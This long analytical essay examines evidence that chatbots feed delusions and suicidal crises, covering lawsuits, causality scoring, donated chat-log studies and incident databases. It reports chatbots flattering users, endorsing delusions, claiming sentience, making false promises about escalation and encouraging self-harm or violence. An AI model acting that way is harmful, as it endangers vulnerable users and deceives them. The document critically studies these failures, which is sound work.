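Adler and the UCSF psychiatrists each chose what to report, but in a lawsuit both sides choose excerpts to support a legal argument. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, filed by Adam Raine's parents, lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. The family's lawyers therefore had reason to select the passages in which ChatGPT behaved worst. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

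OpenAI has to dispute that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, so it points to his earlier suicidal thoughts and to the more than 100 times that, by its count, the chatbot referred him to help. According to Bloomberg Law, the company told the court that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT was not the cause. The public cannot check this while the transcripts are under seal.

Counts can mislead as much as quotations. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Raine did, and that self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers. Both numbers may be right but show less than they seem to. A chatbot's replies are usually much longer than a user's messages, so it will mention most subjects more often. A message urging someone with suicidal thoughts to call a crisis line also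 mentions suicide, so the family's count and OpenAI's count of referrals to help may include some of the same messages. The Center also says that Raine's use of ChatGPT escalated dramatically. If he sent ten times as many messages, a tenfold rise in flags would leave the rate per message unchanged.

More useful figures would be the share of Raine's messages about suicide that received encouragement, the share that received a referral to help, and how both changed over time. Anyone with the full transcripts and a written coding rule could calculate them.

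Even combined, excerpts from both sides aren't a fair sample. Lawyers have little reason to quote the homework questions or the ambiguous replies that help neither side, though these may make up most of the record. An adversarial process still has an advantage over a sympathetic news story, because each side has a strong incentive to find what the other left out.

The Raine case is now one of 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate the first 12 and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Judge Stephen Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists both *Raine* and a *Brooks v. OpenAI* among those 12. According to KQED, the families are still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

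### How medicine judges causation in one patient

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a drug. They cannot observe the same patient without the drug, so they work through a fixed set of criteria. Two schemes are in wide use.

The first comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which collects reports of suspected drug reactions from around the world. Assessors put each case into one of six categories:

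- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no disease or other drug can explain the event, the patient improved plausibly after stopping, and the event is a specific, recognized condition. If necessary, the event also returned on restarting.
- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping. Restarting is not required.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event. Information about stopping may be missing or unclear.
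- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and other explanations are plausible.
- **Conditional:** a proper judgment needs more data, which assessors may still be gathering.
- **Unassessable:** the information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it.

The second is the Naranjo scale, published in 1981. It has ten questions, and the points for the answers add up to between −4 and 13. A total of 0 or less makes a link "doubtful," 1 to 4 "possible," 5 to 8 "probable," and 9 or more "definite" (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment*).

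Both schemes give weight to dechallenge (stopping the drug to see whether the patient improves) and rechallenge (restarting it to see whether the problem returns). If a rash fades when a patient stops a pill and comes back when they take it again, the patient serves as their own comparison. The inference that the pill caused the rash depends on the assumption that nothing else changed at the same time. Doctors rarely restart a drug after a dangerous reaction, so rechallenge evidence often comes from patients who restart it themselves.

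### Scoring Ms. A's case

Ms. A's case best suits these criteria because her report covers medical history, treatment and a second exposure. The table shows two scores for her case, one that counts unclear evidence in favor of the chatbot explanation and one that gives no points for it. An answer of "unknown" or "not applicable" scores 0.

| Naranjo question | Yes / no | Generous | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
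| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the exposure began? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | +2 | 0 |
| 5. Could other causes alone have produced it? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 |
| 6. Did it return when the patient received a placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 |
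| 7. Did tests find the drug in body fluids at a toxic level? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Did severity follow the dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to an earlier exposure? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5 (probable)** | **−1 (doubtful)** |

The two readings differ first on timing. Ms. A arrived at the hospital hours after a night of messaging the chatbot, during which her conviction grew. This favors the chatbot explanation. But one of her early questions was about an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find." If that reflected a delusion rather than a grieving person's hope, the delusion may have begun before the chatbot wrote anything about him. Two points for timing still seem fair, since the fixed belief that led to her hospitalization came later.

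The dechallenge is weak evidence. Ms. A stopped using ChatGPT when she entered the hospital, but her doctors also stopped the stimulant and gave her antipsychotics and a sedative for sleep. Any of these changes might explain her recovery. The rechallenge has the same weakness. Before the relapse, she had returned to ChatGPT, but she had also stopped cariprazine, resumed the stimulant and antidepressant, and lost sleep.

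The relapse is even harder to score because the product had changed. The scale was designed for drugs, whose active ingredients are known. If the harmful exposure here is chatbot use in general, the delusion came back on re-exposure, which would add two points under question 4. If it is affirmation of a false belief, GPT-5 gave her little of it and looks more like a placebo, and a relapse on placebo subtracts a point under question 6.

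The case scores two points for timing, loses one for other causes and gets none for the confounded or unclear items, for a total of 1, or "possible." It is also "possible" under the WHO-UMC scheme, because "probable" requires other explanations to be unlikely, and Pierre and colleagues list several likely ones.

Experienced assessors also disagree about other causes in ordinary drug cases. Lopez and colleagues compared a junior assessor's scores, made with the help of AI agents, against an expert consensus on 1,562 drug-event pairs. The scores for other causes matched 85% of the time, but Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the matches could have arisen because one answer was far more common than the others.

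### Items that do not fit a chatbot

Two of the ten questions have no good equivalent for a chatbot, because it has no toxic concentration to measure in the blood and no agreed placebo. Pierre and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a patient developed psychosis after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors could score the bromide, which a laboratory can measure in blood, but not the chatbot's advice.

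Researchers can only partly measure dose. They can count hours or messages, but the patient controls both, and a growing delusion can keep someone typing all night. Unlike the contents of a tablet, the content of the exposure also depends on the patient. Ms. A asked for magical realism and got more of it. A worsening illness can therefore produce a stronger exposure, which makes it look as though the exposure is worsening the illness.

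Convention determines what counts as objective evidence. Staff at the hospital observed Ms. A's rapid speech, and the logs preserve some of what she believed. But Lopez and colleagues' system classes all psychiatric events as symptoms that patients report, so none of them can earn the point for objective evidence.

Without the placebo and blood-level questions, the highest possible Naranjo score falls from 13 to 11. If assessors also leave out the questions on dose and objective evidence, it falls to 9. That is the minimum for "definite," so a case needs full marks on all six remaining questions, including the one about previous conclusive reports. Until assessors accept some earlier case as conclusive, no chatbot case scored this way can reach "definite," however strong its evidence. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot was harmless.

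Other public cases are harder to score than Ms. A's. Brooks stopped believing in his discovery while he was still exchanging messages with ChatGPT, so he did not recover because he stopped using it. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleges that weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT convinced him that he was Jesus and led him to attempt suicide. He logged back in days after waking up in hospital, and the chatbot allegedly "tried to coax him back to that dark place," according to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026). This second exposure, as one party to a lawsuit describes it, would count as a positive rechallenge only if the delusions also returned.

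### Does the chatbot supply the delusion's content or its cause?

Delusions have long involved the technology of their time. People with psychosis have believed that the radio or television was sending them messages, but we don't usually conclude from this that broadcasting causes psychosis. Pierre and colleagues raise this objection against their own case. They write that technological themes have become common in delusions, and that some AI-associated delusions may simply reflect how familiar chatbots now are. If so, these patients would have become just as ill without a chatbot and believed something else, and the recent press coverage could be a moral panic.

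They reply that a television does not answer, whereas Ms. A's chatbot responded to her particular belief, added material to it and reassured her when she seemed to doubt her sanity. Dohnány and colleagues propose a general mechanism in which a chatbot's tendencies and a user's biases form a feedback loop that strengthens false beliefs and increases isolation. Their computer simulations show that such a loop can work in principle, but not that it made any particular patient ill.

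The reply convincingly explains how Ms. A's first delusion developed. In the logs, the chatbot introduces "digital resurrection tools," and a radio can't do anything comparable. The reply is less convincing about why she became psychotic, because the same belief returned three months later with little encouragement. Chat logs can help separate these two questions in other patients. That may be one reason UCSF's psychiatrists hope to learn from more of them, as described in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

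The content of a delusion can determine what a person does, but the objection also assumes that it matters less than the cause. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorder, reportedly came to believe in April 2025 that he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. Nolan, drawing on Rolling Stone's reporting, recounts that Taylor told ChatGPT he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, and only later ones urged him to get help. He charged at officers with a knife that day, and they shot him dead. His psychiatric disorders may well have made him vulnerable to some delusion with or without a chatbot, but his grievance against OpenAI took shape in his conversations with ChatGPT.

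## Collections of transcripts donated by people who were harmed

Ms. A's logs show how one delusion grew. To learn whether the same steps recur in other people, researchers need many logs coded the same way. Moore and colleagues built the main collection of this kind from 19 users' logs, which contain 4,761 conversations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* and *DelusionEval* draw on the same logs.

### How the 19 users entered the sample

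Moore and colleagues advertised their survey on a private social media site, through public announcements and by word of mouth. The survey asked people to describe their experience and upload their chat logs, and every question was optional. The Human Line Project passed on other logs with its members' consent. Journalists referred some users after investigating the events described in their logs, and their reporting confirmed those events. Many donors also gave interviews that matched their logs, so there is little reason to doubt that the logs are authentic. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with nine people who say they went through such a spiral.

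The team excluded eight non-English logs, as well as logs that were hard to parse, such as image files, and logs without evidence of delusions. Little is known about the 19 people who remained. Only four, three men and one woman between 30 and 55, gave their age and gender.

The logs also vary widely in size. One user contributed 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, and the top two contributed almost half. Five users donated a single conversation each, the shortest with 125 messages. Those five logs may show the worst episode but little of what led up to it. Eleven logs have timestamps, and each covers at least 346 days. With records this long, researchers could compare a person's messages before and during a spiral, which would partly make up for the lack of a control group. Moore and colleagues instead report rates over whole logs.

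### From 53 codes to 28

Five team members read samples from the logs, plus three full logs, and listed the themes they noticed. They also drew on psychiatric rating scales for psychosis. In three rounds, people and a language model labeled the same messages, and the team revised the definitions wherever the two disagreed. The list shrank from 53 codes to 28.

Eight codes cover delusional content, and eight cover suicide, self-harm and violence. Six cover sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). Four cover friendship and romance between user and chatbot, and two cover the user's isolation and psychiatric diagnoses. Each code has a written definition with examples. For instance, a message endorses a delusion if it expresses apparently genuine belief in something impossible or extremely implausible. The definition excludes fiction, jokes, astrology and common religious beliefs.

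Moore and colleagues kept codes partly because they were common in these logs, so the high rates they found in the same logs are less surprising than they look. They say their codes describe what happened to these users and cannot distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

### How far to trust the labels

The LLM judge was a version of Google's Gemini 3. It read each message together with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted the message, from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes and 9 for the codes on harm and a few others.

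To check the judge, the team took 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Half were messages the judge had matched to the code, and half were chosen at random. Three researchers labeled each message without seeing the judge's answer. The judge's labels matched the majority's 77.9% of the time, with a Cohen's κ of 0.566. Agreement among the researchers was 0.613 on a version of κ for three or more raters, so the judge did almost as well as one could expect on questions on which careful readers disagree.

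However, most of the judge's errors were false matches. It missed only 8 of the 191 messages that people matched to a code, but it wrongly matched 116 of the other 369. Among the random messages, it found 49 matches and people found 25. If the same were true of the whole collection, the reported rates would on average be about twice what human readers would find.

The accuracy varies greatly between codes. The table's first column gives the average of the 19 users' rates, and the second gives the share of the judge's matches that the human majority upheld.

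| Code | Average share of messages | Matches upheld | Judge's κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | 0.50 |
| Chatbot raises metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| Chatbot gives the user or ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | 0.25 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | 0.36 |
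| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot claims or implies it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | 0.89 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | 0.40 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | 0.90 |

The evidence that chatbots claimed to be sentient is therefore much firmer than the evidence that they misrepresented their abilities. For the misrepresentation code, the preprint gives a κ of only 0.08 in its text and 0.25 in its table. This low agreement is unfortunate because the code covers false promises like the one ChatGPT made to Allan Brooks about escalating his conversation. The researchers barely agreed with one another on grand significance (κ 0.17), so the problem may lie as much in the definition as in the judge.

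### What the logs contain

The preprint gives conflicting figures for three headline results. It puts the number of users who expressed romantic interest at both 15 and 19, the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at both more than 80% and more than 70%, and the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts at both 17% and a third. In their summary of the published version, Moore and colleagues give 15 of 19 users for romantic interest, more than 70% for sycophancy and 33.3% for encouraging violent thoughts, so those are the figures to use. Two of the conflicts have likely explanations. The 17% matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence, and may be a slip. The 15 matches the number of users with at least five romantic messages, so the other four may have sent only a few.

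Even the correct figures are easy to misread. The 70% for sycophancy includes messages that restate what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. The summary's figure of more than 45% of all messages that "show signs of delusions" includes any message with at least one of eight codes, such as metaphysical themes or treating the chatbot as a person. Users endorsed a delusion, which is a narrower code, in 15.5% of their messages.

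Some results also depend far more than others on the heaviest users. Averaged across users, chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9.1% of their messages. Pooling all the messages raises this to about 21.5%, because the romantic messages were concentrated in some of the longest logs.

In one of the most striking results, a chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to express romantic interest in the three messages after a user did so. This is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. The pooled rate implies a baseline chance of about 52% that at least one of any three chatbot messages is romantic. Odds 7.4 times as high correspond to a chance of about 89%, which is a large difference but less than a doubling. Some of the difference must also arise because romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, whoever started them.

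### Longer conversations and responses to crisis

Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative position. Conversations also tended to continue longer after claims of sentience.

These results could mean that affectionate chatbots keep people talking, or that people who talk for longer become more affectionate. Differences between users could also produce them. One user's typical conversation had 196 messages, while another's had six. If the users who hold long conversations are also the ones who flirt, romantic messages will predict longer conversations even if they don't prolong them. The analysis widened its margins of error to account for clustering, but it did not restrict comparisons to conversations by the same user,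 which would have removed this problem.

Two researchers read every user message that the judge had labeled as suicidal or violent, and kept 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. This removed false alarms, but it could not recover messages the judge had missed, such as those that refer to suicide with a euphemism.

Within three messages of a user's suicidal statement, chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent statements, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

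The figures on violence are the most alarming in the study but also among the least certain. The full hand check covered the users' messages, while the judge labeled the replies. In the sample check, people upheld only three of ten labels for encouraging violence and three of ten for discouraging it. The judge may be more accurate right after a threat, when the subject is clear, but a third of the 82 exchanges is only about 27, few enough for someone to read them all. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, so the rates may largely describe how chatbots answered two people.

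In one exchange, a user vowed to kill people at an AI company, and the chatbot suggested that he attempt a resurrection first and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

### Do chatbots lead users or follow them?

The chatbots endorsed delusions more often than the users did, but they may have been agreeing at length with what the users already believed rather than leading them into delusion. *The Dynamics of Delusion* tests this by checking whether delusional messages from one side help predict later ones from the other.

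The study's model has four pathways of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. Each delusional message gives an impulse to the pathways that start from its sender, and the impulse then fades. The influence z stored in a pathway changes with each turn of the person or chatbot at the receiving end:

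z now = e^(−λ) × (z before + new impulses)

A larger λ makes the influence of delusional messages fade faster. The model multiplies z by a strength, β, and adds the result to the log-odds that the next message endorses a delusion. If delusional messages arrive faster than their influence fades, the influence accumulates.

The table gives the estimates. A half-life is the number of the receiver's turns it takes for half the influence to fade. The fourth column, calculated from β and λ, shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds that the receiver's next message is delusional.

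| Pathway | Strength β | Half-life (turns) | Effect on odds at next turn | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |

For a typical user and chatbot in a conversation with no delusions so far, the model estimates about a 7% chance that the chatbot's next message will endorse a delusion. One delusional message from the user raises this to about 21%, but the effect is nearly gone two turns later. One delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message will be delusional from about 5% to 8%.

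The chatbot's influence on itself is the strongest overall, because it lasts long enough to accumulate. After a long unbroken run of delusional replies, the estimated chance that the next reply is delusional is about 81%, even if the user has said nothing delusional. The researchers conclude that developers should test both whether a chatbot avoids bad replies and whether it can recover after one.

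To test whether chatbots influence users at all, the researchers removed the chatbot-to-user pathway and refitted the model. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the labels, fell from −128,698.67 to −130,192.91. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference, 2,988.49. The pathway has three parameters (its average strength, its variation between users and its rate of fading), so the statistic would be around 3 if the pathway made no difference.

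Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the result, but the effect is small. On average, the full model gave each user label a probability less than 1% higher, in relative terms, than the reduced model did. The statistic is large because the users sent about 181,000 messages, and even a slight improvement in predicting each one adds up.

### Why prediction is not proof of cause

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" another if it improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own history provides. A real influence should produce this pattern because causes come before their effects, but a worsening illness that isn't recorded in the logs can produce it too, as the researchers acknowledge. An experiment that deliberately varied how a chatbot answered deluded people would provide better evidence, but they consider it unethical.

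Labeling errors can produce the same pattern. Suppose a user states a delusion, the judge misses it, and the chatbot agrees in a message that the judge labels correctly. The user then repeats the belief. In the data, the chatbot appears to express the delusion before the user does, although the user stated it first. The judge missed two of ten delusional user messages in the check, and the model does not account for such errors.

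Another problem is that the judge saw each message with the three before it, usually two from the other side and one from the same side. If a user writes "Yes, exactly, let's keep going" after a chatbot has announced a cosmic mission, the judge has to use the chatbot's message to decide whether the user is endorsing a delusion. This context often makes the label more accurate. But if a delusional context makes the judge more likely to label an ambiguous reply as delusional, the labels will depend on each other even where the beliefs do not.

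This bias could be large enough to matter. The judge labeled about 15% of user messages as delusional, and people rejected four of the 12 labels they checked. At that rate, about five in every 100 user messages are falsely labeled delusional. One delusional chatbot message is estimated to increase the share of a typical user's messages labeled delusional by only about three in 100. If the false labels fell mainly after delusional chatbot messages, they could account for much of that increase. The judge was instructed to use earlier messages only to settle a message's meaning, which should reduce the bias but may not remove it. The comparison with human labels can't reveal the bias, because the people saw the same three messages as the judge.

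The longer-lasting influences are harder to explain this way. Half of the chatbot's influence on itself remains after two and a half of its own turns, when the original message is no longer in the text shown to the judge. This influence also has a known mechanism: the chatbot's earlier replies stay in its context. A persistent topic could still account for part of the pattern.

The researchers could measure the bias by having the judge relabel a sample of user messages with the chatbot's messages hidden or replaced with harmless ones. Outsiders couldn't do this because the planned data release contains the labels without the text.

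Reading the text can also show things that yes-or-no labels leave out. Micky Small once asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. According to CBS News, which saw hundreds of pages of her logs, it answered a year and a half, but added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for "much longer." Small already believed in past lives, but her question was ordinary, and the chatbot introduced the mysticism in its answer.

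### Another way to sample: chats that users made public

In the summer of 2025, reporters at The Wall Street Journal found another source of transcripts, one that did not require victims to come forward. Sam Schechner had heard that many ChatGPT conversations were publicly indexed online, and the data reporter Sam Kessler helped him collect them, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. The Journal searched 96,000 publicly shared transcripts. It found dozens that "exhibited delusional characteristics," Landymore reports. In these chats, the chatbot supported delusions about religious awakenings, otherworldly origins and scientific discoveries.

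Unlike the donated logs, this collection has a denominator. If "dozens" means 50, about one shared chat in 1,900 looked delusional. But this rate applies only to shared chats, which are not the "random assortment" Landymore calls them, because ChatGPT conversations are private by default. Such chats become public when users create links to them and the Internet Archive preserves the pages, according to Slashdot's summary of a similar analysis by The Washington Post. Some users may not have known that their chats would become public.

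The Journal's method probably overrepresents grandiose delusions and underrepresents suicidal conversations, because someone who believes he has overturned physics has more reason to share a link to his conversation than someone planning suicide. The awards entry argues that similarities among the cases point to a risk in the chatbot's "basic programming." The similarities do make it less likely that the cases are explained only by the users' personal circumstances, but they may partly reflect which kinds of conversation people tend to share and the reporters' search for delusions.

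Readers of shared chats also usually can't tell whether the person was hospitalized, lost interest the next day or was writing fiction, while donated logs come with at least the donor's account of what happened. But people can share a chat without deciding that it harmed them. The two collections have different biases, so a pattern that appears in both, such as chatbots endorsing supposed scientific discoveries, is less likely to result from how either was sampled.

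### Who is missing from the donated logs

Donated logs will tend to understate how often harmful chatbot episodes end in death, because people who died can't donate their own records. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' sample died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, but for such a log to reach researchers, someone else has to know that it exists, get into the account and be willing to share it. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a user has told no one else, family and friends may not think to look for a log. Reporters could find the ChatGPT conversations of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, only because he had posted them online.

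People who are still deluded are missing for a different reason, which is that they don't think they were harmed. SPIRALS, the Stanford-led research group that runs the project, recruits donors on a page with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" A man who still believes that ChatGPT helped him make a great discovery would answer no. Support groups similarly select for people who recognize their delusion. One member, who no longer believed it, told Michigan Public (2026) about the time "when I thought I was communicating with a digital god." A relative can sometimes donate for someone who is still deluded, but most donors have probably recovered at least in part. Researchers who searched these logs for what ends a delusional spiral would therefore have few ongoing spirals for comparison.

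The results of both studies come only from conversations in English, so they can't show whether chatbots support delusions more or less readily in other languages, such as Spanish or Hindi. The studies may also lack transcripts from teenagers. Only four donors gave their age, and none was under 30, although several of the best-known lawsuits concern minors.

The most serious gap for identifying warning signs is the lack of controls, meaning heavy users who came to no harm. Some people presumably send a chatbot 20,000 messages, call it a friend, discuss consciousness with it late at night and remain well. They have little reason to respond to a call for harmful experiences, and publicly shared chats are a poor substitute because they seldom include a person's full history. The companies have these records, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized data with independent researchers,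 including borderline cases in which a worrying pattern of use led to no reported harm.

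## Incident databases and what never reaches them

Unlike donated logs, which record a few people's conversations in detail, incident databases list thousands of events, but most entries contain only what reporters wrote. Three of these databases are in wide use. The AI Incident Database (AIID) follows the example of aviation and computer security, where engineers learn from shared records of past failures. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The third is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository.

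### How the databases collect and count

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and human editors group the reports about one event into a single incident. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found between 1 and 58 reports per incident in a March 2025 copy of the database. Most submitters had sent only one report, but a handful, mainly current or former editors, had sent hundreds each, so coverage depends partly on what those few people read.

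The OECD monitor takes clusters of news articles from a news-tracking service and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can count a death and the lawsuit that follows months later as two incidents. Articles about general trends also end up in the database.

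| | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | An event in which an AI system leads to one of several listed harms; hazards form a separate group | A "sudden" event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis |
| Who selects entries | Editors, from public submissions | Language models, from news articles | Human reviewers |
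| Size | 1,618 numbered incidents by the end of July 2026 | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 | Well over 1,000 incidents that the AIID lacks |

The databases overlap, and Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues merged them in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). They joined records that shared a web link or an AIID number, discarded OECD entries in which no AI system had contributed to actual harm, and used language models to compare similar records dated within 45 days of each other. The models had to keep doubtful pairs separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident, so some duplicates probably remain. By September 2026 the merged set held 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor alone.

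Neither the number of recorded incidents nor their share of AI news measures how dangerous AI is to use. News reports often treat growth in these databases as growth in harm. Booth (2026), for example, cites AIID figures that rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 as a sign that AI's potential for harm has become clearer. According to the OECD, however, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both trends can be real, since people use AI more and reporters write about it more.

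How editors work also affects the counts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new AIID entries for the three months to January 2026. Atherton (2026) reports 148 for May through July, but these include a cluster of reports from Kosovo and older incidents that editors had only just processed.

### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a 29-year-old graduate student to die after the student asked for help with homework. That incident easily passed all six filters. A hypothetical case for comparison is a lonely person who chats every night for eight months with a chatbot that agrees with their suspicions about their relatives, and who gradually stops seeing those relatives.

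A harm reaches an incident database only if someone notices it (detection), someone recognizes that an AI system contributed (attribution), and a record of it survives (recording). The student saw the message at once, its source was clear, and there was a short chat to show. The lonely person may think that breaking with the family was a wise decision, the relatives may blame an old quarrel, and eight months of messages can vanish with a deleted account.

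At the disclosure stage, the record has to reach someone who will report it. The student spoke to CBS News, but few families would call a reporter about an estrangement. At the capture stage, a database has to pick up the report, which is more likely for an English-language broadcaster than for a local paper in another language. Finally, the event has to fit the database's scope. AIAAIC looks for a sudden event, and the estrangement can't be dated to a single day. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, warn that harms that build up over time are unlikely to appear in either AIAAIC or the AIID, because both define an incident as a single event.

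Small differences at each filter compound because the chances of passing multiply. Suppose there are six filters, and one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each while another has a 50% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the second. Even if both were equally common, the first would appear 34 times as often.

Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to have good coverage of acute, dramatic and novel harms to individual, English-speaking consumers who have the means to complain. They expect other harms to be missed, such as those from a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. These would probably never be recorded, because no applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model. Delusional spirals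 develop slowly, so the databases probably contain mostly those that ended in a death, a crime or a lawsuit.

Companies could fill some of the gaps but seldom do. The AIID began tagging official responses from developers and deployers in 2023, and Richards and colleagues found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US financial regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them in those filings. OpenAI is not in this sample because it does not file such reports, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the sample except Google's parent, Alphabet.

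### From four cases to four million conversations

A raw count of incidents combines how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often that use leads to harm. To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues first write a question with four fixed parts (SORT): the subjects at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In their main case study, they ask in how many conversations per calendar year a US user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them.

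The researchers first searched the databases, using a language model to match AIID incidents to their question. It found two matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Eight of these 14 describe individual people, and the other six are safety tests or articles about a general pattern. A similar search of the OECD monitor produced eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, four cases remained.

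Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a hard lower bound on harm, but the AIID result shows that even a lower bound needs checking. The language model estimated that the 2025 entries included between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of them came from two entries, one of which was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. That estimate counts people who may have been at risk, whether or not a chatbot answered them badly.

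The researchers then built a much larger estimate from usage data. For each month, they multiplied three quantities:

failed conversations = at-risk share of weekly users × user-weeks × share of bad replies

They estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States (about 18%). They used OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users for the at-risk share. From OpenAI's published model scores, they estimated the share of bad replies at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

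This gives about 4 million at-risk conversations and 2.4 million failures in 2024, and about 12 million conversations and 4 million failures in 2025. Failures rose by about two-thirds, while the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues call this trajectory "mitigating" because use is growing but each use is becoming less harmful. They stress that total harm can still rise on a mitigating trajectory, as it does here.

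However, the falling rate comes from OpenAI's scores for its own models. Each month's failure rate is the score OpenAI gave its default model at the time, applied to every chatbot on the market. The database cases don't affect this rate, and the user numbers affect only how much weight each month gets. The table shows the result under some other assumptions.

| Assumption | Failures, 2024 | Failures, 2025 | Failure rate |
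|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 2.4 million | 4.0 million | 60% → 33% |
| Other companies' chatbots stayed at 60% | 2.4 million | 5.3 million | 60% → 44% |
| ChatGPT's improvement did not carry over to real use, and other chatbots did not improve either | 2.4 million | 7.2 million | 60% → 60% |
| Chatbots fail half as often in real use as in OpenAI's tests | 1.2 million | 2.0 million | 30% → 17% |
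| At-risk share of users was half as large in 2024 | 1.2 million | 4.0 million | 60% → 33% |

If ChatGPT accounted for 60% of chatbot use after July 2025, as in the second row, the rate still falls, but by much less. The third row matters most for long conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that models differ in how much they degrade as a conversation goes on, and a model can improve on OpenAI's tests without improving as much after thousands of messages.

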